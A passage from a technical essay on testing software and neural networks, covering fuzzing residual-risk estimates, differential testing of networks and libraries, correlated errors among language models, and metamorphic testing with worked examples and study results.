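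In symbols, if a random input takes a certain edge with probability p, the chance that the edge first appears on input n + 1 is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in the first n inputs is n · p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing this by n gives the estimate, p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. For a rare edge, the estimate is only slightly too high, which is safer than being too low.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, use this kind of estimate as an upper limit on residual risk, the probability that the next input reveals a bug nobody has found. They treat a bug as one kind of item the fuzzer can encounter, so finding a new bug cannot be more likely than finding a new item of any kind. The limit applies only to inputs that the fuzzer generates. The residual risk in GitHub's web server under random 32-bit paddings is about one in 4.3 billion per request, but an attacker who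 has read the code can trigger the bug with a single request.

The estimate can be far too high when a single input reaches many new edges at once. Lee and Böhme describe an imaginary program in which most inputs run 20 to 30 pieces of code, but a rare kind runs about 1,000. After 99 inputs, 4 pieces have appeared exactly once, and the estimate is 0.04. The next input is the first of the rare kind. It raises the number of pieces seen exactly once to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, as though every further input would reach ten new pieces. Lee and Böhme therefore count the inputs that contain at least one piece seen exactly once, rather than the pieces. Here 3 of the 100 inputs do, so the corrected estimate is 0.03. If two inputs had produced all 20 edges in the earlier example, the correction would reduce the estimate from one in 50,000 to one in 500,000.

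They checked the correction on real programs by running the fuzzer for the same number of inputs again. After a day of fuzzing the font library FreeType, the original estimate implied that the fuzzer would reach 425 new pieces of code in the second period. The corrected estimate implied that 59 inputs would reach new code, and 58 did. It was less accurate for the image library libpng, where after six hours it implied nine such inputs and there was only one. Across eight programs, the corrected estimate's typical error was about a fifth of the original's.

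Guided search causes an error in the opposite direction. Good-Turing assumes that every input comes from the same random process, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes the process whenever it saves a new seed. In the "FUZZ" example, the fuzzer needs an average of 1,024 runs for each letter, so it reaches "FUZa" after about 3,072 runs. At that moment only one input has reached anything that no other input has, so the corrected estimate is 1 in 3,072. The real chance that the next input finds the last letter is three times as high, 1 in 1,024, because the fuzzer now starts from "FUZa". The estimate averages over the earlier runs, which started from worse seeds.

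Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that an engineer who relied on the ordinary estimate might stop a guided campaign when it would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated risk level. One of their remedies uses only the data collected since the fuzzer last saved a seed. Another makes a separate estimate for each seed and weights it by how likely the fuzzer is to choose that seed next. Lee and Böhme combined the second remedy with their own correction, which reduced the error in guided campaigns by up to a factor of ten.

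## Can neural networks be tested by comparing them with one another?

Differential testing needs systems that should agree. Developers can get them by running one network on different software, making a smaller copy of it, or training several networks for the same task. A disagreement is strong evidence of a fault in some of these cases and weak evidence in others.

### DeepXplore

DeepXplore (Pei et al., 2017) was the first well-known system to test neural networks by comparing them with one another. It takes several networks trained for the same task and searches for an input on which they disagree. Like a fuzzer, it starts from seeds, such as ordinary photographs, but it calculates how to change them instead of doing so at random. A network's output varies smoothly with its input, so DeepXplore can work out, for every pixel, whether brightening it slightly would bring the networks closer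 to disagreeing. These effects together form the gradient. DeepXplore then changes the input step by step in the direction of the gradient, a method called gradient ascent. Training uses a similar calculation to change a network's weights, which DeepXplore leaves fixed.

1. Take a seed that all the networks put in the same class c, such as "car".
2. Pick one network, j, at random to become the dissenter.
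3. Pick a neuron n that no test has yet switched on, meaning that its activation has not exceeded a threshold.
4. Change the input slightly in the direction that increases the objective below.
5. If network j now chooses a different class from the others, save the input. Otherwise go back to step 3.

The objective for an input x is

objective(x) = Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x).

Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, and fₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n. The sum keeps the other networks classifying the input as "car", the second term pushes network j away from that classification, and the third activates the unused neuron. λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of the three terms.

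Suppose three networks assign "car" the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, DeepXplore is trying to make the third disagree with the others, and λ₁ is 1. Without the neuron term, the objective is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.8. If darkening the picture changes the probabilities to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.3, the objective rises to 1.3. DeepXplore can also measure smaller changes, such as a drop from 0.9 to 0.89, while the third network still classifies the picture as a car. A fuzzer trying to satisfy a four-byte comparison gets no such sign of partial progress.

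Unrestricted gradient ascent could turn a photograph into something no camera would produce, so DeepXplore may only brighten or darken the whole image, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. To keep an Android app working, it may only add entries to the manifest, the file that lists the app's components and permissions.

Pei and colleagues tested three networks for each of five tasks, with 2,000 seeds per network.

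| Task | Data | Disagreements found per network |
|---|---|---|
| reading handwritten digits | MNIST | 827 to 1,968 |
| classifying photographs | ImageNet | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| steering a car | Udacity | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| detecting malicious PDF files | Contagio, VirusTotal | 789 to 1,253 |
| detecting malicious Android apps | Drebin | 2,000 |

DeepXplore needed about a second on a laptop, on average, to find each input on which the networks disagreed. The researchers counted each disagreement as an error by at least one network, rather than checking the thousands of inputs by hand. When they needed a correct answer, they used the majority's. Retraining three digit-recognition networks with 100 of the new images, labelled by majority vote, raised their accuracy by 1 to 3% more than retraining with other kinds of added images.

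The totals do not measure how many faults the networks had because, as Pei and colleagues acknowledge, tiny changes to one successful image can produce many more with the same underlying cause. Some images may also have become so dark that a person could not classify them either.

The neuron term was meant to make the tests more varied. In one trial on digits, it reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776 and raised the share of neurons switched on only slightly, from 69.4% to 70.6%. The average change to an image grew by 19%, which the researchers took as greater diversity. But this figure measures how much the images differed from their seeds, and images that differ greatly from their seeds can still resemble one another.

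### The same network in two libraries

A comparison gives much stronger evidence when both systems run the same network. The network's weights and formulas determine what the output should be, so two software libraries running it should agree except for rounding. If the network misclassifies a picture, both libraries should reproduce the mistake.

*CRADLE* (Pham, Lutellier and colleagues, 2019) compared how 30 trained networks performed on three libraries, TensorFlow, Theano and CNTK. It used Keras, a tool that can run one network on several underlying libraries. One network recognised a petri dish when run on TensorFlow but labelled it an analog clock on CNTK.

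The fault was in batch normalization, a step that rescales activations by subtracting their mean and dividing by a measure of their spread. A small constant ε prevents division by zero. The code should have divided by √(variance + ε), but for CNTK it divided by √(variance) + ε. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.001, the two divisors are 1.0005 and 1.001, so the mistake hardly matters. With a variance of 0.0001 and the same ε, they are 0.033 and 0.011, and the faulty result is about three times the correct one. The bug caused inconsistent classifications for 580 of 5,000 photographs.

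An ordinary accuracy test can miss such a bug. Another affected network, which identified dog breeds, had 29.9% accuracy with either library, although the two libraries disagreed about individual pictures. A tester who judges the libraries by whether they label a picture correctly can also blame the wrong one. In a different case, a faulty TensorFlow backend correctly labelled a picture of bananas, while CNTK, which was working properly, labelled it "tennis ball".

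Rounding complicates the comparison because libraries organise their arithmetic differently. The outputs of Theano and CNTK always differed, by up to about 0.00001. Pham and colleagues therefore compared where each library ranked the correct label. A library scored 16 points for ranking it first, 8 for second, then 4, 2 and 1, and nothing for ranking it below fifth. They flagged an input if the two libraries' scores differed by at least 8. With this rule and a similar one for steering angles, they found seven bugs that caused wrong outputs, and they also found five that caused crashes. None was a false alarm, and developers have fixed nine of the twelve.

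Later tools examine libraries in more detail. In *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (2026), Duan, Dong and colleagues compared individual functions across seven libraries. They sorted 2,563 functions into 676 groups whose members should do the same thing, and found 72 discrepancies. Developers have confirmed 25 and have not yet settled 41. In one confirmed case, TensorFlow returned infinity for a statistical function whose correct value was about 3.83.

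A more common test runs one library on both the main processor and the graphics chip and compares the results. When Duan and colleagues repeated 50 of their cases this way, the library gave the same wrong answer on both chips every time, so only a comparison with another developer's library could reveal the errors.

Comparisons within one library still find other bugs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *May the Feedback Be with You!*, present FUEL, a fuzzer in which language models write small test networks. FUEL runs each network step by step and again after the library's compiler has optimised it. It treats two output numbers a and b as equal if

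|a − b| ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 · |b|.

FUEL found 104 previously unknown bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, and developers confirmed 93 of them as new.

The servers that run language models can also change what a model writes. In 2025, a compiler bug on one of the three hardware platforms that run Anthropic's Claude affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks (InfoQ, 2025). *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) sorted 102 bugs that produced wrong text. Many caused garbled characters or endless repetition, which are easy to notice, but 17 caused output that varied between settings or programs even with randomness turned off. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes a fuzzer that sends overlapping requests to vLLM and SGLang, then replays suspicious ones under controlled conditions and checks the model's probabilities.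 The fuzzer found 15 vulnerabilities, including some that let one request silently corrupt the answer to another.

### A model and its compressed copy

Developers often compress a model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. They want the copy to behave like the original but don't expect an exact match. A disagreement between the two models therefore indicates that compression has changed the model's behavior, even if the code has no bug.

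Compression can change a model's answers without changing its accuracy. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which a model and its compressed copy each answered 85 of 198 geography questions correctly, but 34 answers had changed from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right. This was the most extreme case with equal accuracy in a large collection. Half of these 68 changes were improvements, so a disagreement between the two models does not necessarily mean that compression caused an error.

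Compressing a model seems to disproportionately damage its answers to questions the original was already unsure about, according to earlier work described in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026). For image classifiers, testers can search for the affected inputs, as DeepXplore does. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) presents one tool for this and another that used the inputs to repair up to 48% of the deviations.

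Answers may also change for reasons other than compression, such as a restart or the server processing the request together with different ones. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes earlier work that first measures how often such changes occur, then counts only the changes above that rate. For example, if 3% of answers changed after a restart and 5% after compression, compression would account for only 2 percentage points.

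The same caution applies when customers check whether a company is running the model it advertises. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights. Some may have used compressed copies without saying so. But *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that the serving software can change the outputs even when the weights are the same.

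### Separately trained language models

The written C standard could settle most of the disagreements that Csmith found between compilers. Separately trained models have no such standard. If two models read a handwritten digit differently, at least one is wrong, but two entirely different summaries of a novel can both be good. Researchers who compare language models therefore often look for systematic differences and leave people to decide which ones are failures.

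Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, compared how well pairs of models predict existing text. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each word in context, across about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and other sources. For each word, they combined the two models' probabilities with 768 numbers representing the word's meaning and use. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each item with a few features from a large set, then grouped similar words on which the models performed differently. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the groups, and the researchers corrected or discarded bad labels.

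Some of the groups were very specific, such as archaic spellings and dialect, which the larger Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models predicted better than the smaller ones. Llama and OLMo models of the same size had the most differences, though their average performance was almost identical. Llama was better at predicting quotation marks and tabs, and OLMo at commas and semicolons. The chat version of the smaller Llama model was much worse on average than the version without chat training, yet it did better in 17 of the 26 groups where the two differed.

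Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether these differences appeared in text the models write. They made eight predictions about which model would use a certain word or symbol more often, and six of the predicted differences were statistically significant. However, a difference in how well two models predict commas is hardly a failure of either model. The method can suggest where to look for failures, but it has no oracle for recognising them.

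Other tools compare the models' replies directly. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tests a method in which two models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A third model lists the differences between each pair of replies, and the system groups these into statements of the form "Model A does X more". With so many replies, some apparent patterns will arise by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) guards against this by proposing differences from one set of prompts and testing them on another.

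That second tool compares a model with a modified version of itself, which gives the tester a better oracle. For instance, a developer who has trained a model to forget certain facts expects most of its other behaviour to stay the same. If the model also becomes ruder, the developer can recognise an unintended change without a general standard of politeness.

### Errors that all the models share

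Pei and colleagues recognised that DeepXplore, like any differential test, misses mistakes that all the networks share. They thought this unimportant in practice because most networks are built and trained independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs had already cast doubt on that kind of assumption. The networks in DeepXplore's tests were also less independent than those programs, because the three networks for each task were trained on the same dataset.

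A small example shows how much independent errors matter. Three models answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong about a given question is 0.1³ = 0.001. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and that exactly one is wrong, 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.243.

Now suppose that 50 of the questions involve a popular misconception that all three models have learned. Each model still makes 100 errors, but 50 of them are on these questions. The other 50 are spread independently over the remaining 950 questions, so the error rate there is 50/950, or about 5.3%. The table gives the expected number of questions in each case.

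| Models that are wrong | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 729 | 808 | all agree, correctly |
| one | 243 | 135 | disagreement, majority right |
| two | 27 | 7 | disagreement, majority wrong |
| three | 1 | 50 | all agree, failure hidden |

The hidden failures rise from 1 to 50, which is half of each model's errors. Majority voting gives 57 wrong answers instead of 28. A tester who sees only the disagreements could easily conclude that the models are more reliable, because the number of disagreements falls from 270 to 142.

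Shared training data can cause such errors. Pei and colleagues trained one network to recognise digits from correctly labelled data and another from data in which 30% of the 9s were labelled as 1s. DeepXplore generated images on which the two disagreed, and the researchers then searched the training data for similar images and found 95.6% of the mislabelled 9s. This worked because one network had learned from clean data. If both had learned from the mislabelled data, they would probably have made much the same mistakes, and the comparison would have revealed little.

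Language models from different companies also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Comparing models may therefore become less useful as they improve.

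Random picking is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and a mistake in the answer key would make all the good models "wrong" together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, estimating from the other models how often two wrong answers to the same question match. This removes the effect of a tempting option, but it also hides any misconception that all the models share.

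Language models also make similar errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3, though these figures come from earlier research on other questions.

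Shared errors are also a problem when testers use one language model as the oracle, or judge, of another's answers. If both models make the same mistake, the judge marks a wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Still, a comparison can reveal a failure even when most of the models are wrong, because one differing answer is enough. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so all 15 could have given the same wrong answer to at most 1.6% of the questions. Comparing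 the models would therefore have flagged nearly every question that any of them got wrong, but someone who knew Colombian law would have had to decide which answer was right.

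## Can neural networks be tested by changing the input in a known way?

Metamorphic testing checks whether a known change to the input has the expected effect on a model's output. It needs only one model, so it can catch a mistake that every model makes, which comparing models would miss.

Testing by changing the input in a known way suits neural networks because people often cannot state the right output but know which changes should not affect it. Nobody can specify the correct steering angle for every photograph of a road, but a slight blur should not change it. Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that a label (the right answer a person has attached to an input) can check only that input, whereas one metamorphic relation, such as the blur rule, can check millions of unlabelled inputs. Developers who build on a ready-made language model often have no labels, because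 they needed none to build their product.

### Rain, fog and steering angles

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested the networks that placed second, third and sixth in a public competition to steer a car from camera images. It altered road pictures in nine ways: changing the brightness, changing the contrast, shifting, scaling, slanting, rotating, blurring, adding rain and adding fog.

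The simplest relation would require exactly the same steering angle before and after the change. But a car can safely take the same road at slightly different angles, so this rule would cause many false alarms. Tian and colleagues allowed a tolerance instead:

(h − a)² ≤ λ · E.

Here h is the steering angle a human driver chose, a is the network's angle for the altered picture, and E is the network's mean squared error on unaltered pictures. The tester sets λ. DeepTest still needs labelled pictures because the rule uses the human's angle. Its only metamorphic part is the assumption that this angle is still correct after the picture is altered.

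The angles run from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for 25 degrees. One of the networks, Chauffeur, had an E of 0.06. If λ is 5, the squared error may reach 0.3, so the network may be off by about 0.55 (√0.3), or almost 14 degrees. The number of reported failures depends heavily on the choice of λ.

| λ | Seven simple changes | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 |
| 5 | 330 | 741 | 4,448 |
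| 10 | 3 | 63 | 2,801 |

With λ set to 5, the total was 6,339 failures, including 820 from combined changes. The researchers reviewed these and judged 130, about 2%, to be false alarms. The total is still a poor guide to the number of faults, because 4,112 of the fog failures came from a single network and may all have the same cause.

Some changes make the relation false. Rotating a picture by 30 degrees changes the direction of the road, so the original steering angle may be wrong. Tian and colleagues therefore ignored any simple change that shifted a network's average error by more than a set amount. This filter removes false relations but can also remove valid ones. If a network went badly wrong on nearly every slightly darker picture, its average error would rise, and the filter would discard darkening as an unfair test.

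### Ten stray points

In 2018, two researchers used a relation that needs no tolerance to test Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo can use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces more than 100,000 points per frame. A filter uses a map to discard points outside the "region of interest", the roads and junctions where the car can drive. A neural network then groups the remaining points into obstacles.

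According to Baidu's description of the filter, points outside the region should not matter. The researchers required that adding a few such points never make an obstacle inside the region disappear. For example, an insect 100 metres away should not hide a pedestrian in front of the car. For convenience, they compared only the number of obstacles and recorded a failure if it fell. This check misses cases where a real obstacle vanishes and a false one appears, so the results below are probably too low. For each row, the researchers scattered random points over 1,000 recorded frames.

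| Points added outside the region | Frames in which the number of obstacles fell |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 121 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

The software stopped detecting cars, cyclists and pedestrians. In one frame, ten points were enough to hide a pedestrian. Baidu's engineers confirmed the error nine days after the researchers reported it. The error was hard for them to dispute because the relation came from their own specification. Zhang, Towey and colleagues later found that changes in brightness also made Apollo's camera software detect obstacles inconsistently (*Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, 2023).

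### Tweets about airlines

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method for testing language systems. It includes invariance tests, in which a change to the input should leave the output the same, and directional tests, in which the change should move the output a certain way, or at least not the other way. The researchers ran these tests on commercial services that rate how positive or negative a text is, using unlabelled tweets to airlines. They ignored changes of 0.1 or less in a service's scores. The table gives the percentage of tests that each service failed.

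| Change to the tweet | Expected effect | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| replace a place name | none | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| replace a person's name | none | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 |
| add a random link or user name | none | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 |
| add a phrase such as "You are lame." | not more positive | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 |

These companies already tested their services and fixed the bugs that customers reported. When Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for one of the services, the team thought of roughly 30 tests, about half of them metamorphic. The team had time to build only about 20 but still found many bugs it had not known about.

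CheckList also includes a relation that hardly depends on the meaning of words. When a model judges whether two questions have the same meaning, their order should not affect the answer. Reversing the order changed the answers of two research models in 4.4% and 2.2% of cases. Each change means that one of the two answers was wrong, whatever the questions were.

### Half a million tests of language models

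Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) later ran a larger study of general-purpose language models, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks. They built 36 of these relations into a tool, LLMorph, and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The models had to answer questions about a passage, judge whether one sentence follows from another, rate sentiment, and identify how two things in a text are related. Ordinary code made the simple changes, such as typing errors, while Hermes 2 wrote the paraphrases.

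One simple change is to add random spaces to the input, which should not affect the answer. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) gave GPT-4o a passage stating that a cirque is the area in which a glacier forms, and asked which features glaciers form. The passage doesn't name any, and GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown". With extra spaces in the text, it answered "cirque".

On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes, but it varied much more between relations. The highest rate, 80%, came from swapping two things whose relation runs in one direction, such as a parent and a child, which should reverse the answer. A rule of logic had one of the lowest rates, almost zero: if sentence A implies both B and C, the model must not say that B contradicts C. This rule is easy to satisfy because two of the three possible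 answers are allowed.

The GPT-4 version in this study dates from November 2023, so its failure rate shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current models. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) survey 93 studies, including a test in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed some yes-or-no answers after small edits to the input, more than 30% of them in some settings. There is less evidence for the newest models, and some of it concerns a different kind of paraphrase, rewording the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) says it is unclear how much of this rewording current models tolerate, but cites signs that Anthropic's Mythos can tolerate some forms of it after extra training.

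### A paraphrase that changes the answer

In the cirque example, the extra spaces clearly didn't change the question. A paraphrase is more likely to change it. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, and a customer asks its chatbot about a lamp.

| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| "I received the lamp on 1 March. Can I return it on 5 April?" | no |
| "The lamp reached me on 1 March. Can I send it back on 5 April?" | no |
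| "I bought the lamp on 1 March. Can I return it on 5 April?" | it depends on the delivery date |

The second question means the same as the first, so a chatbot that answers them differently has made a mistake. The third means something different, because a lamp bought on 1 March may have arrived a week later, in which case the customer still has time. But it looks like just as good a paraphrase, and a program that rewords sentences might well produce it. The test would then fail a careful chatbot that answered "no" to the first question and "it depends" to the third, and pass a careless one that looked only at the dates and answered "no" to both.

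The careless chatbot also shows why tests should include changes that ought to alter the answer. A model that answers "no" to everything passes every test that requires the answer to stay the same. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore combines seven changes that preserve the meaning of a problem with one that changes it.

Another remedy is to use only changes that provably preserve the meaning. *FormInv* (2026) sorts rewordings of mathematics problems into eight families. Four follow from formal rules, as when "√x ≥ 0" becomes "0 ≤ √x". Three, including synonyms and the passive voice, preserve the meaning only in some contexts. The last includes changes such as replacing "iff" (if and only if) with "exactly when", and people have to check the results. Restricting a test to the four formal families would avoid many false alarms, but the wording would vary less than it does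 among real users.

### How many of the alarms are false?

Cho and colleagues checked a sample of their results by hand. They drew three violations at random from each combination of model, task and relation, nearly a thousand in all, and divided them among three researchers. About 62% were real failures. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Earlier studies of other language software had found similar rates, so language models do not seem to make false alarms more common.

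The most common cause was a change that altered the input too much or too little. In one case, the tool was supposed to add a spelling mistake to "What is the capital of Chile?" but turned "capital" into "apitpul". That word is so garbled that misreading it is little evidence of a fault in the model.

Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. Two correct answers can use different words, so LLMorph uses a small neural network to score their similarity and treats scores of at least 0.8 as a match. The network sometimes gave too low a score to "unknown" and a longer answer with the same meaning, which caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering. Some questions also have several right answers. For example, a model can correctly identify Charles II as the son of Charles I in one output and as his successor in the other.

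A fuzzer with a sanitizer produces hardly any false alarms, so it can run unattended. LLMorph reported 99,099 violations, too many to check by hand. If 38% of them were false, as in the sample, there would be almost 38,000 false alarms. The true number may differ, because the sample gave rare violations as much weight as common ones.

Terragni, who worked on LLMorph, suggests tracking the failure rate over time instead. If a developer runs the same tests on each new version of a product, the number of false alarms should stay roughly constant, so a sudden rise in the failure rate would indicate that something has gone wrong. He advises starting with five to ten relations that fit the product.

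### When the outputs vary by chance

Because language models usually pick tokens at random, the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question with probability p and to a paraphrase of it with probability q. If the tester runs each once, the answers differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If p and q are both 0.8, this comes to 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so about a third of the tests would violate the relation even though the paraphrase has no effect on this model.

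The remedy is to run each version many times and compare how often the model says "yes". With n runs of each, the difference between the two observed shares has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n).

For n = 100 this is about 0.057, and chance alone produces a difference of more than twice that, or 11 percentage points, in only about one test in twenty. A tester could therefore accept 80 and 72 "yes" answers but report 80 and 50 as a failure. With 1,000 runs of each version, the tolerance shrinks to less than 4 points, but every test takes 2,000 runs. At either sample size, 100,000 tests of a perfectly consistent model would still produce about 5,000 false alarms.

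Zheng and colleagues note that many studies run each input only once or a few times, and they recommend repeated runs and statistical tests. One system they describe, AgentAssay, can return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" or "fail".

Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine more times. In all ten runs, 28% failed every time, and 62% failed more than half the time. So most were not accidents, although the researchers did not rerun the tests that had passed, some of which might have failed on another try. Repetition did not separate real failures from false alarms. Among the false alarms caused by a bad change to the input, 46% recurred every time, compared with 21% of the real failures. This makes sense, because a question whose meaning has changed will keep getting a different answer.

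### Agents and retrieval systems

An agent is a language model that acts through other software, for example by booking flights. Two requests for the same flight may lead to different conversations, but they should leave the same booking in the airline's database. Zheng and colleagues describe a benchmark, ReliabilityBench, that compares these end states and ignores the wording of the conversations. The tester therefore doesn't have to decide whether two conversations mean the same thing, but still has to make sure that the two requests mean the same thing.

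Another tool in the survey looks for agents that complete tasks inefficiently, without requiring the tester to work out the best plan. It changes a simulated household task in ways that should not make a better plan possible. If the agent then finds a more efficient plan than before, its original plan was not the best one.

Many products use retrieval, in which a search component finds relevant documents and the language model answers from them. The search component converts sentences into lists of numbers and looks for similar lists. One team tested this step with sets of three sentences, two with the same meaning and a third with a similar structure but a different meaning. The search component often matched the sentences by structure instead of meaning. Another team made small changes to the personal details in requests, such as a person's demographic group, and found that up to a third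 of the relations were violated. They concluded that the search component can itself add bias before the language model processes any text.

### People choose the relations, machines choose the cases

Fuzzers find bugs partly because random inputs aren't limited to what a programmer can imagine. Metamorphic testing keeps some of this advantage. The researchers who tested Apollo had to think of the rule that distant points shouldn't matter, but they didn't have to guess which frames and ten points would make it miss a pedestrian.

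Sometimes the cases cover conditions the tester didn't plan to test. Engineers at the Fraunhofer research centre in Maryland tested a drone in a simulator by rotating the scene, which should not affect how it flies. They rotated all the objects but not the sun, so in some positions an unplanned shadow fell across the landing pad, and the drone had trouble landing.

Testing a model by changing its input can miss a fault if the tester doesn't think to change the part that triggers it. Suppose a model gives bad financial advice whenever a message contains a date in 2031, and nobody suspects it. A tester who adds spelling mistakes or replaces names will not find the fault, because the date remains and the advice is equally bad before and after the change. A tester who doesn't suspect 2031 could still find the fault by replacing each date with a random one from a 100-year period that includes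 2031, using questions where the date shouldn't affect the advice. Each test would have a 1% chance of using a date in 2031, so the chance of doing so at least once in 500 tests is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

Different testers think of different tests. Ribeiro and colleagues had already tested Microsoft's service when they met the team behind it, but the team suggested tests the researchers had not thought of, such as whether the service understood hashtags like "#IHateYou". Both groups knew the subject well, and a third group might have thought of more tests.

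Language models can suggest additional relations. In one method covered by Zheng and colleagues' survey, a model proposed relations for a program used in nuclear safety design, and experts reviewed them. The method produced all 44 relations that experts had already identified and 24 new ones. In a study of 37 programs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggested some valid relations that human testers had overlooked, along with plausible but wrong ones. Because these models learned from human writing, they are probably better at recalling what an expert might have thought of than at finding a property nobody has considered, though no result in the survey settles this.

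Even a perfect list of relations would miss consistent errors. CheckList includes ordinary tests with known answers, one of which used sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The three commercial services misjudged between 90% and 100% of these sentences. Replacing "plane" with "food" would probably have produced the same wrong rating, so the services would have passed an invariance test. Similarly, a language model that repeats the same false claim however the question is worded violates no paraphrase relation.

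Cho and colleagues could measure how often this happens because their test questions came with answers. The model's original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and in nearly three quarters of those the relation held anyway. The 37% is an overestimate because the answer keys rejected some valid answers. The tests also found failures that the answer key alone would have missed. In 11% of all tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed, often because the model got the changed version wrong.

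### No line to fix

When a fuzzer crashes a program, AddressSanitizer prints where the error happened, and a programmer can usually correct it there. A violated relation does not even show which of the two outputs is wrong. As Terragni points out, the cause may lie in billions of weights, which the developer of a product often did not train and cannot change. The developer may be able to reword the instructions to the model or filter its outputs, but neither changes the weights.

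Developers who can train the model usually add the failed cases to its training data. Baidu's engineers suggested this for the lost obstacles, although a filter written in ordinary code should already have removed the stray points. Tian and colleagues tried it on one of their steering networks, using two thirds of their artificial rain and fog images for training and the rest for testing. The network's mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on the fog images and from 0.13 to 0.07 on the rain images. It also fell slightly on the original images. But the same image-editing effects produced both the training and test images, so the network may have learned to handle those effects rather than real weather.

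## What could take the place of a code path in a neural network?

A coverage-guided fuzzer uses code coverage to select which inputs to keep. This does not work for a neural network, because a single input often runs every line of code. Since 2017, researchers have proposed at least a dozen replacements, nearly all based on neuron activations. The closest counterpart to a code path is the activation pattern, a record of which neurons are on or off for one input.

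### One pattern, one calculation

A ReLU neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on, passing on its summed input unchanged. An activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, define an activation region as the set of inputs that share one pattern. Within a region, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so it computes a single linear function (plus a constant). A different pattern usually gives a different function, much as a different path through a program's if-statements gives a different calculation.

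Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, and three neurons:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, y), c = max(0, x + y − 1).

Its output is a + b − 2c. Neuron a switches on when x > 0, b when y > 0 and c when x + y > 1, so each changes state along a straight line in the plane. The line for a divides the plane into two regions, and the line for b crosses it and makes four. The lines for a and b cut the line for c into three pieces. Each piece splits one region in two, so the total is seven.

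| Neurons that are on | Example (x, y) | Output of the network |
|---|---|---|
| none | (−1, −1) | 0 |
| a | (1, −1) | x |
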